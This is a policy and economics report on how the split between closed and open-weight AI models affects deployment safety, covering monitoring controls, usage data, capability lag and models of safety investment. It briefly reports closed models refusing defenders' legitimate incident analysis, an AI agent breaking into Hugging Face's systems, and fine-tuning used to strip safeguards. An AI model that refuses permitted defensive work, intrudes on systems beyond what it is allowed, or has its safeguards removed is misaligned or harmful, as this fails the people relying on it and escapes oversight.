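# How the market split between closed and open AI models affects the safety of deployed systems

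## Open models, closed models and the safety claims in dispute

Most companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) products build them on a model that another organisation trained. These models are either closed or open-weight. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6, keeps the model to itself and sells access through an app or a programming interface (API). Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi or OpenAI's gpt-oss. The difference matters for safety because it largely determines who can see what people do with a model and who can step in when something goes wrong.

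People who download an open model get a file of weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. The largest open models have more than two trillion weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises the parts of its input, and so how it behaves. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

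Open-weight models are not the same as open-source software, although the press often uses the terms interchangeably. Open-source software comes with what a programmer needs to rebuild it. A developer who releases a model's weights usually withholds the training data and much of the code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot reproduce it or check what it was trained on. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls this "open distribution" in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026). He wants developers to release the code, the tooling and either the training data or an auditable account of it. With the weights alone, safety researchers can study a model's internals and attack it with the same tools a criminal would use, but they need the training data to trace a harmful behavior to the data that caused it.

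### Three routes to a user

A small firm that wants a chatbot for its customers can rent a closed model from the developer. It can also rent an open-weight model from a host, a company that runs models on its own servers for paying customers, or download the weights and run them itself. In each case the firm is the builder, and its customers may notice no difference.

| | Developer's own service | Host running open weights | Builder's own machines |
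|---|---|---|---|
| Log use | Developer, unless it has exempted the customer | Host, if its policy and the customer's settings allow | Builder only |
| Block a request | Developer or builder | Host or builder | Builder only |
| Ban an account | Developer can cut off the builder | Host can, but the builder can go to another host | Nobody can cut off the builder |
| Repair the model | Developer, for everyone at once | Developer can publish a fix; the host or builder has to adopt it | Developer can publish a fix; the builder has to install it |
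| Withdraw the model | Developer | Host, from its own servers only | Builder only |

Developers use these controls daily on their own services. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found commercial technology in production for fifteen of twenty possible controls on running models, including account identity, output filters, rate limits and an off-switch. The finding holds only where the company running the model cooperates and the user has modest skills and resources.

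Developers of closed models can also repair or withdraw them after release. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

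Developers do not always monitor the use of their closed models, though. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can have their prompts and responses left out, and they then become responsible for policing their own users. OpenAI reserves the right to end an exemption where it needs to investigate a severe risk. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, runs other developers' models on its Bedrock service. Under its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* policy, AWS stores flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models and all traffic for Claude Fable 5, in both cases for up to 30 days and with an exemption for some customers. It does not share the stored traffic with the developers. AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from this storage, so whether it stores traffic for an OpenAI model depends on whether the weights are public. One plausible reason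 is that anyone AWS turned away could download gpt-oss.

Companies that specialise in hosting open models tend to log less. Fireworks promises in *Zero Data Retention* not to store prompts or outputs for open models unless the customer opts in, and to keep only metadata such as the length of a request, though one of its interfaces stores conversations for 30 days unless the customer turns that off. Together AI reserves the right to monitor use and to suspend customers who break its terms or pose a credible risk of harm. But its customers can switch off storage, and they are responsible for complying with each model's terms. A host could do most of what a closed developer does, but how much it does is a business decision.

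Once a builder runs the weights on its own machines, the developer has only legal tools left, namely a licence and perhaps an acceptable-use policy. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. Only 21.2% cited a use policy, and 61.4% had permissive licences that leave little legal room for one. The first figure is slightly low because it omits Alibaba's policy for Qwen, which the models' documentation doesn't mention. Even an enforceable policy is of little use if the developer can't detect breaches.

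Fixes to open-weight models have the same problem, because they reach only the products whose builders choose to install them, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Their co-author Z.AI is a Chinese company that releases open weights, so this is a concession against its own interest. Developers also cannot take back a release. Casper and colleagues put downloads of the larger gpt-oss model at more than three million a month, and those copies would keep working if OpenAI stopped distributing it. Keeping a model closed at first preserves the option to open it later, which is a reason to release in stages. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first and published the full weights only after its safety evaluations.

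### Changing a model and guarding it

Builders rarely use an open model unchanged. Many fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour, as a bank might do with transcripts from its help desk. A derivative is a model made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging an existing open-weight model, and people also make derivatives of derivatives.

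Distillation doesn't require access to a model's weights, so it works on closed models too. A developer collects one model's outputs and trains another model on them. Developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning as a service, and customers have used it to weaken safeguards, but the developer runs the job and can inspect it.

Safeguards come in two layers. Model-level safeguards are those the developer trains into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent. System-level safeguards operate outside the model and include filters, usage logs, identity checks and account bans. When a developer publishes weights, the model-level safeguards are included, but the system-level ones remain on the developer's servers. A developer can ship a filter alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues say users can trivially disable it. They also expect that enough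 fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's model-level safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removal difficult.

### What can go wrong in a deployed product

Some failures are ordinary product faults in which nobody intends harm. The GPT-4o update was one, and a bank's chatbot that misstates the terms of a loan would be another.

Deliberate misuse requires someone with a harmful aim, but that person need not be skilled. Tse and colleagues distinguish four tiers of actor, from ordinary users to organisations with resources similar to a developer's, and stress how the tiers interact. A professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for people who couldn't have removed them themselves. The largest models are a partial exception, because running them takes substantial hardware and expertise.

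The remaining failure is loss of alignment, the behaviour and limits that the developer trained into the model. No attacker is involved; a builder fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose and weakens its safeguards by accident. No closed-model developer monitors the resulting product. Özcan and colleagues add that standard tests often fail to flag the change, so the builder may ship the product without knowing.

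Tse and colleagues leave out the danger of humans losing control of AI systems when they describe the risks of open-weight models. They find no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this danger worse.

### The exchange of July 2026

The current dispute developed after the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of taking American research through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

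Industry responded with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Twenty-five organisations signed the version that Nvidia published under the same title (2026). Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI were among those that signed later, but Anthropic did not sign.

Much of the letter is about economic growth and American leadership, but it also makes a case about safety. The signatories argue that closed models can suffer breaches or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them for advanced capability creates "a small number of single points of failure". They say open weights let a broad community examine models and fix weaknesses, and give defenders tools comparable to those of attackers. They concede that developers cannot control weights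 after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

Anthropic's shutdown in June fits both sides of this argument. It showed that a closed developer can withdraw a model everywhere at once. It also showed how a withdrawal affects customers, and Landay cites it as a warning about those effects.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's site. He wrote that open weights could carry more risk than closed models because they are very hard to guard or monitor and nobody can withdraw them. He rejected a ban, arguing that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones to worry about, and described open models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, tighter controls on chips for China, and action against large-scale distillation.

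The two sides disagree most sharply over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, but they are partly talking about different fields, and each could be right about its own. The signatories have cyberattacks in mind. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where an attacker with a capable model might weaponise a virus quickly while a vaccine campaign takes years.

That same month, an attack on Hugging Face gave the signatories' side a new example. An AI agent broke into the company's systems, and its response team tried to analyse the attack with closed models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that the team then completed the analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that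 it had never released. The case is good evidence that a safeguard can obstruct a defender, but much weaker evidence for open weights in general, because a closed developer could lift such refusals for vetted security teams, and publishing weights would not obviously have stopped the break-in. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted systems and having a self-hosted model in reserve.

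Axios, in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), observed that a company's business model helps predict its position. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them. Fireworks and Together AI, which both signed the letter, are in the business of hosting open models, and Hugging Face distributes them. Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing to list its shares. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this was the goal. OpenAI is harder to place because it sells closed models but also gives away gpt-oss and signed the letter. These interests are a reason to prefer evidence from people who sell neither kind of model, though they don't make any company's claims false.

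Despite the headlines, neither side wants a ban. Both accept that release is irreversible, that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, and that abusive distillation should be met with targeted legal and commercial measures. Both favour testing, although only Amodei asked for it to be compulsory. US policy has so far followed neither side. In August the White House set out voluntary pre-release tests for the most cyber-capable closed American models and left out American open-weight models, as Xinhua reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). By November officials were considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, without adding new restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

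Underneath the positions are five questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. Does central monitoring prevent harm? A ban stops an abuser only if somebody notices the abuse and the abuser has no other model to turn to.
2. Does alignment survive modification? Builders fine-tune, compress and distil models for everyday reasons, and the developer's safety training may not come through intact.
3. Does open release add misuse? What counts is marginal risk, the harm beyond what people could already do with existing tools, closed models included.
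4. Does concentration cause shared failures? When many products rest on one model, a single fault or a single government order can hit them together. A handful of popular open models could pose the same problem, with no one able to repair every copy.
5. Does competition raise or lower spending on safety? Cheap open models squeeze the profits that pay for a closed developer's testing and monitoring, but rivalry might also lead companies to compete on safety. Neither the signatories nor Amodei offered evidence on this.

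## Usage and revenue data: who builds on which models

The importance of each of these questions depends partly on how many products are built on each kind of model. Published estimates of the open-weight share of AI use seem to conflict, ranging from 11% to 62%, mostly because the sources measured different things at different times.

### Traffic through gateways

Nobody can observe all AI use, so much of the public data comes from gateways. A gateway gives builders one interface to many models and passes each request to the model the builder picks. It measures traffic in tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write.

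Several of the best-known figures come from one gateway, OpenRouter. In August 2026, eight of its ten most used models by tokens had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). That month DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, overtook Google in the number of requests, after Google led for 51 weeks. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open technology and signed the July letter.

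A top-ten list shows which models are popular but not how much traffic each one carries. In principle, the two closed models on the list could handle more tokens than the other eight combined. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* cites a report in which Chinese models' share of enterprise tokens on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% by mid-2026.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual sample. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that it accounts for just under 1% of the market for running language models. Nagle told MIT Sloan that it attracts people who are more willing to use open models, because the service is meant for switching between models. Even so, closed models handled close to 80% of its tokens between May and September 2025 and took nearly 96% of the revenue. Nagle also holds a position at the Linux Foundation,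 which signed the July letter, so this result is unfavorable to his own side.

Open-weight models have also gained share on a second gateway, run by the web-hosting company Vercel, which carries traffic from finished products. Their share of its tokens rose from 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), and to 36% in July. It reached a record 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). But only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers used any open-weight model in June, so a minority of heavy users probably accounts for much of the growth, which could reverse if a few large customers switched to closed models.

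### A third of the work for 4% of the money

Mozilla announced in July 2026 that open models account for about a third of "real-world AI usage" and earn 4% of the revenue. Its chief technology officer made a broader claim in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026), writing of a third of the world's AI work. The data can't support a claim about the world because, according to *Mozilla Report* (Carey, 2026), they come from a survey of 1,494 developers and a dataset of 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a gateway with about 1% of the market.

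Mozilla's estimate may also pair a newer usage figure (a third) with an older revenue figure (4%). The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same Mozilla report for a 20% share of tokens and 4% of revenue, both of which match what Nagle and Yue measured in mid-2025.

The mismatch matters when the figures are used to compare prices. With a third of the tokens and 4% of the money, open models would earn about a twelfth as much per token as closed ones. The mid-2025 figures give about a sixth. Vercel's figures are easier to compare because both come from the same gateway in the same month. In July 2026, open-weight models had 36% of tokens and nearly 9% of spending, which also gives about a sixth.

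Krikorian attributes the gap between usage and revenue to lock-in, because closed developers make money by making their surrounding software hard to leave. That may be part of the reason, but another likely cause is that any host can run an open model, so hosts have to compete on price. Either way, revenue greatly understates how much people use open models.

### The enterprise survey

A contrasting claim is that three developers supply 88% of production API use at US enterprises. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) repeated it in September as an argument for open weights. Its author works for Reflection, an AI company that signed the July letter.

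From 7 to 25 November 2025, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 AI decision-makers at US companies for *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). The firm has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. Respondents reported how much of their AI workload ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each company's use and checked them against published accounts, so the results approximate shares of spending. Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Open-weight models had 11%, down from 19% a year earlier, and Chinese open-weight models had 1%.

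The three companies' combined share is more reliable than their ranking. Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm and a signatory of the July letter, surveyed 100 chief information officers at very large companies and found that 56% of their spending on models went to OpenAI, twice Menlo's figure. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* adds that the officers expected OpenAI to hold 53% in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18% each. That would give the three companies 89% together, almost exactly Menlo's total, but with a different leader.

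The 88% covers less of the market than it seems to. Tully and colleagues estimate that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, including $12.5 billion on model APIs and $19 billion on finished applications such as ChatGPT Enterprise and coding tools. Their spending estimate also leaves out hosts such as Fireworks, which builders pay to use hosted open models.

The figure also came from a November 2025 survey, so it was almost ten months old when the World Economic Forum published it. In the last four of those months, the open-weight share of Vercel's traffic more than quintupled. Enterprises may have moved much more slowly than Vercel's customers, but the survey was too early to show whether they did.

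### Why the figures can all be true

Suppose a bank and a start-up process the same number of tokens, the bank with Claude under a contract with Anthropic and the start-up with DeepSeek through OpenRouter. At a sixth of the price per token, the open model accounts for half the usage but about 14% of the revenue. A survey of large companies covers only the bank, and OpenRouter's ranking covers only the start-up. All of these counts are correct, and they would still differ with more respondents or more tokens.

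A hospital that downloads Qwen and runs it on its own machines pays no one per token and sends no traffic through a gateway, so revenue and traffic data largely miss its use. A repository may record the download, but download counts are a poor measure of use because automated systems can fetch the same file repeatedly and a single copy can serve a whole company. Krikorian counts two million open models on Hugging Face, but that total is an even poorer guide to how many people use each one.

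Some of this hidden use is probably large. Tully and colleagues report that Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for the AI features its customers see and that Cursor, a popular coding tool, built its own model on Qwen. If such a company runs the model itself, its customers don't appear in the gateway data. Cursor's customers might appear in the enterprise survey only as users of Cursor.

The data also leave out consumer apps. Using ChatGPT on a phone doesn't involve OpenRouter or Vercel, and Tully and colleagues cite research that only about 27% of ChatGPT use is for work. This gap matters most when estimating how many ordinary users would encounter a faulty or badly guarded model. The right measure for that is the number of people, or the number of conversations if the number of people isn't available. Token counts are misleading because a coding agent left running overnight can use more tokens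 than thousands of short chats.

Vercel's breakdown of its July traffic is the closest thing to evidence on consumers. Google's share of the tokens in personal-assistant products fell by more than half in one month, while DeepSeek's more than tripled. So builders can move ordinary users from a closed model to an open one quickly, and the users may never notice. But the data come from one gateway and don't cover the big developers' own apps.

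### How concentrated the market is

Antitrust authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. If three firms share 88% of the market equally, each has 29.3%, and together they contribute 3 × 29.3², or about 2,580 points. The remaining 12% adds at most 144 points if one firm has all of it, and much less if many small firms split it.

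The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission's 2023 merger guidelines define a highly concentrated market as one with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800, down from 2,500 in the 2010 guidelines. The enterprise API market exceeds both thresholds, and Menlo's actual shares put it further above them than equal shares would.

Those guidelines are about mergers and market power, though, so they count firms that compete for customers. For safety, it often makes more sense to count hosts or model families. Monitoring depends on the host, while shared failures depend more on the model family, because models with a common lineage may have the same flaw. These calculations, which all leave out the small remainder, show that the result depends heavily on what is counted.

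| What is counted | Shares used | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Three equal shares of 88% | 2,580 |
| Developers | 40%, 27% and 21%, from Tully and colleagues | 2,770 |
| Developers | 53%, 18% and 18%, the chief information officers' forecast for 2026 | 3,460 |
| Hosts (hypothetical) | Three equal developers, each selling half directly and half through a different cloud company | 1,290 |
| Hosts (hypothetical) | The same, but all three use one cloud company | 2,580 |
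| Individual models | All traffic on Vercel's gateway, July 2026 | At most 1,320 |
| Open-weight families | Only the open-weight traffic on Vercel's gateway, June 2026 | About 6,000 |

The two host rows assume the same developers. If each developer sells half its service through a separate cloud company, six organisations run the models and the index falls below the 1,800 line. If they all sell that half through the same cloud company, it carries 44% of the traffic and the index returns to 2,580. Real shares by host would be more useful than either scenario, but the market surveys report shares by developer.

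The row for individual models gives an upper limit. DeepSeek's V4 Flash had nearly a fifth of Vercel's tokens in July and 70% more than the next model, so no other model can have had more than about 12%. Counted by model, the gateway is not highly concentrated. But this count treats versions from the same developer as separate, even though they often share training data and methods.

The last row is the most surprising. Vercel reported that in June, DeepSeek had 22.6% of all tokens on the gateway and open-weight models together had 29%. DeepSeek supplied about 78% of the open-weight traffic, which made that part of the gateway far more concentrated than the enterprise market for closed models. Several hosts could run DeepSeek's models, so an outage at one would not necessarily stop the others, but a flaw in the weights would be present on every host.

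The ideal measure of correlated failure risk would be the share of deployed products built on each model family, including its derivatives, weighted by how much damage a failure would do. Token shares are a rough substitute. Revenue is a worse one because the cheapest models, which may be used in the most products, contribute little to it.

### How far open models lag

Market share matters much less for misuse. A downloadable model that almost no business uses is still available to anyone who can run it, so the risk of misuse depends on how capable the best open model is. Researchers usually express this as a capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it.

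The research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. For each day, it finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model, and counts the time since then as the lag. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

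For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That was higher than GPT-5's 150.0 but lower than the 153.5 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025. On these scores, K2.6 was at least five months behind when it was released.

The scores are uncertain by several points, however, so Epoch AI uses a more lenient test. It recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counts an open model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag is four months by this test but would be six if the open model had to have the higher score outright, so the headline figure depends on what counts as catching up.

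*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and a simpler rule. It counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the best open model. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December, when it was still the best open model. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives, so an average over several months is likely to be longer than a figure taken at a release.

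Raschka's three-month figure is more comparable to Epoch's six months than to its four, because Raschka's rule has no margin for uncertainty. Even then, the benchmarks and dates differ, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that open models are catching up. Raschka's series shows no steady trend either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, 175 days.

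Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate doesn't settle the trend either, because its average lag of three months, or about 7 points, covered almost three years, from January 2023. A rise to four months over the first five months of 2026 could be a real widening or just a period between good open releases. Mozilla's statement that the performance gap had narrowed to 3% makes the lag seem smaller than these figures show, because a few percentage points on a benchmark can still represent months of development. In Mozilla's own analysis of how long a task each model can complete, open models were about 4.4 months behind.

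The true lag may be longer, because developers can tune their models to well-known public tests, and open models seem to benefit more from this. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

The other reason is that closed developers don't release everything they have. Both Epoch and Raschka measure the gap from the date a closed model is released to the public. If Anthropic had a model as good as Claude Fable 5.1 two months before it released that model, then Kimi K3.1 Pro was about five months behind Anthropic in December, not three. The internal OpenAI model behind the July break-in at Hugging Face would not count in either calculation. Open developers may hold models back too, but the leading closed developers have more to hold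 back. Epoch expects its estimate to be too low for this reason.

The right starting point for measuring the lag between closed and open models depends on the safety question. Someone who wants to misuse a model gains nothing from an unreleased one, so for misuse the relevant lag runs from the closed model's public release to the open model's. During that time, the capability is available only on services that someone could monitor. Governments and companies preparing their defences could start earlier, when the closed developer first sees the capability, but only if the developer tells them.

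The lag can also differ by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in reading photographs of half-assembled furniture. Hardware limits add to the lag. RedMonk considers Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, impractical to run locally, and Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. A person working alone at home may therefore be up to a year behind, while a well-funded group with its own servers is only months behind. That person can close most of the gap by renting the larger model from a host, but the host could then notice what they are doing with it.

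## Economic models of who pays for safety

A developer can do more safety training before it sells access to a model, or a builder can do more afterwards, and each would rather the other paid. Usage data don't show these incentives, but economists and computer scientists have built several mathematical models of them and of the rivalry between developers. None of these mathematical models is fitted to market data, so they help show which assumptions lead to which conclusions but are poorly suited to predicting the size of an effect.

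### One provider and several competing firms

The most detailed model of everyday product safety comes from Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One developer, the provider, sells access to a language model to m competing builders, the firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money or reputation, while the provider loses nothing directly. Events run in this order:

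1. The provider chooses how much safety training to do, n.
2. The provider bargains with each firm separately over the fee for access.
3. Each firm chooses how much further safety training to do on its own data, k.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices fall as they sell more.

Everyone in the model anticipates the later steps when making a decision. The provider cares about accidents only because, in the second step, it can bargain for part of the money that a safer model saves each firm.

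Each unit that a firm sells carries an expected accident cost of

b/(k + n^ρ)^β

The sum in brackets is the total safety level of the firm's product. The firm's training examples are counted by k and the provider's by n. The provider's examples are less relevant to any one firm's business, so Tsoy raises n to a power ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 100 examples from the provider are worth 10 of the firm's own. The exponent β determines how quickly accidents fall as examples are added, and b is the accident cost when the total is 1, the level a provider leaves if it does no extra training. The formula is based on neural scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors tend to fall as a power of the amount of training data.

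Let λ be what a firm pays for one example, and A the profit it loses when its cost per unit rises by one. The firm then minimises Ab/(k + n^ρ)^β + λk. It keeps buying examples until the next one would save less than λ, which happens when the total reaches

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The provider has already supplied n^ρ of that, so the firm buys only the remainder:

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Each firm has a target level of safety and invests enough to bring the provider's model up to it. If the provider invests more, each firm invests less by the same amount, and the product is no safer. Products become safer only when the provider's investment alone exceeds the target. The firms then stop investing, and the provider's work determines how safe the products are.

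Competition enters through A = 2(2 + γ(m − 2))Mq / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1))), where M is the number of consumers and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the firms' products are. Each firm sells roughly q = (1 − a − w)/(2 + γ(m − 1)) units per consumer, where w is the cost of running the model and a covers other costs that would remain even if the model were perfectly trained.

### A worked example

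Suppose there are a million consumers, γ = 0.5, and a + w = 0.4, on a scale where 1 is the most anyone would pay for a unit. Let b = 0.01, β = 1, λ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. The provider pays λ_p = 0.1 per example, a tenth of what the firms pay. It charges by the token and has half the bargaining power (φ = 0.5). These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

With two firms, q is 0.24 and A is 256,000, so the target k_m is the square root of 0.01 × 256,000, or about 50.6. With four firms, q falls to about 0.171, A to about 195,900 and the target to about 44.3. While the firms are still topping up, the provider's most profitable level is

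n = (mφρ(λ/λ_p)(Mq/A))^(1/(1−ρ))

which comes to 4.69², or about 22, with two firms and 8.75², or about 77, with four.

| | Two firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's level, n | 22 | 77 |
| What that adds to each product, n^ρ | 4.7 | 8.8 |
| Each firm's own level, k | 45.9 | 35.5 |
| Total safety level of each product | 50.6 | 44.3 |
| Total that would maximise industry profit | 43.8 | 31.3 |
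| Total that would maximise market welfare | 58.0 | 46.9 |
| Provider's level that would maximise industry profit | 100 | 400 |

Doubling the number of firms from two to four lowers the safety of each product by about an eighth, because each firm sells less and must spread the cost of safety training over fewer sales. The accident cost per unit rises by about 14%. Four firms together also sell 43% more than two, so the combined accident cost rises by about 63%.

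Yet Tsoy concludes that competition generally leads firms to invest more in safety. Tsoy compares their investment with the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit, as a cartel might choose, not with the level in a market of fewer firms. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. With two firms, a quarter of what a firm gains by cutting its accident costs comes from its rival's profit. With four firms, half comes from rivals. A cartel would ignore the gains taken from rivals because they cancel out across the industry, so it would choose a level of 43.8, while two competing firms would choose 50.6.

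The firms in the example invest too little in safety to maximise market welfare, which is consumers' benefits plus the industry's profit. With products this similar, competition would push safety above the welfare-maximising level only if there were at least eight firms. Market welfare leaves out any direct harm that accidents do to consumers. An appendix adds this harm, which usually raises the best level of safety. Adding it can also lower that level, because safer products sell more and some accidents happen however good the training is.

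The provider falls well short of the level that would be best for the industry, choosing 22 instead of 100 and 77 instead of 400, because bargaining gives it only about half of what its work saves the firms. Charging by the token widens the gap slightly, since the fee raises the firms' costs per unit and makes them less competitive. With two firms, each dollar of fees reduces a firm's profit by about $1.07. A flat subscription avoids that extra loss, and the provider would then choose 25 and 100.

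In this example the shortfall wastes money but doesn't make the products less safe, because the firms fill the gap themselves. Raising n from 22 to 100 would cost the provider 7.8 and save the two firms a total of 10.6. The firms would be willing to pay for the increase together, but they bargain separately.

As more firms enter the market, the provider eventually does all the safety work. With these values, that happens at fifteen firms, when the total safety level reaches a low of about 29. The level then rises slowly but never exceeds about 31, which is still below the level with two firms. The figures for larger markets are less reliable because Tsoy's formulas assume that accident costs and savings from AI are small compared with profit margins, and this assumption is harder to meet as the number of firms grows.

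Tsoy excludes catastrophic harm, and increasing b would not be enough to include it. The model includes harm only to the extent that it costs the firm money, through fines or lost customers, and a firm can't lose more than it is worth. A firm would therefore underinvest in preventing a disaster whose damage far exceeded the firm's value, even if the formulas work well for harms such as bad advice from a chatbot.

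### What an open-weight rival changes

Tsoy lists competition from open-weight models as future work and sketches it briefly in an appendix. The sketch bears on the dispute over whether cheap open models reduce the profits that pay for closed developers' safety work. It implies that they reduce the profits without affecting the safety work.

Suppose in the two-firm example that using AI saves each firm 0.01 per unit sold, before accident costs. If the firms' only alternative is to do without AI, the provider earns about 2,307. If they can instead download an open model that is just as good but has had no extra safety training, the provider can charge only for that training, and its profit falls to about 1.4. It still chooses a safety training level of 22, because each further training example saves the firms as much as before and the provider still collects its share of the saving.

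The result holds only while the provider stays in business. The economic model leaves out the cost of training the language model, which a provider that earned 1.4 could not cover. Competition from open models might therefore leave a closed developer's safety budget intact for a long time and then put the developer out of business.

If the provider left, each firm would improve the open model's safety on its own. With two firms, the total safety level would still be 50.6, but each firm would supply 49.6 of it instead of 45.9. With thirty firms, the loss would be larger. Every product would reach about 30 with a closed provider but only about 22 without one, because each firm would have to pay for work that the provider could do once for all thirty.

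The sketch is too pessimistic in assuming that the open model has no safety training beyond the baseline. Developers of open models train safeguards into them and have motives the sketch omits, such as reputation or the sale of chips. But the sketch is too optimistic about users, because it treats them all as firms that pay for their own accidents. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it does not bear those costs and has no target level of safety to reach by adding safeguards.

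### When a weak rule backfires

Governments could respond to underinvestment by setting a minimum level of safety. In Tsoy's model, a minimum for finished products raises safety if it is above the firms' target and otherwise has no effect, and it never leads the provider to invest less. A minimum for the provider's own AI model is much less effective, because the firms cut back as the provider does more. In the two-firm example, the products would become safer only if a regulator demanded a level above 2,560, more than a hundred times what the provider would choose.

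Fines work by raising b, and in the example a fourfold increase in b doubles the target. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost on. These results assume perfect enforcement. Strict rules or heavy fines can also make the model unprofitable to offer or use.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a different conclusion about weak rules. In their economic model, a generalist trains an AI model and a specialist adapts it. After the two agree how to split the revenue, the generalist brings the AI model to safety level s₀ at a cost of s₀², and the specialist then raises it to s₁ at a cost of (s₁ − s₀)². In the simplest case, revenue equals s₁, because customers pay more for a safer product.

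If the two parties split revenue equally and there is no regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, because any further improvement would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. The generalist also contributes 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5 and each party earns 0.1875.

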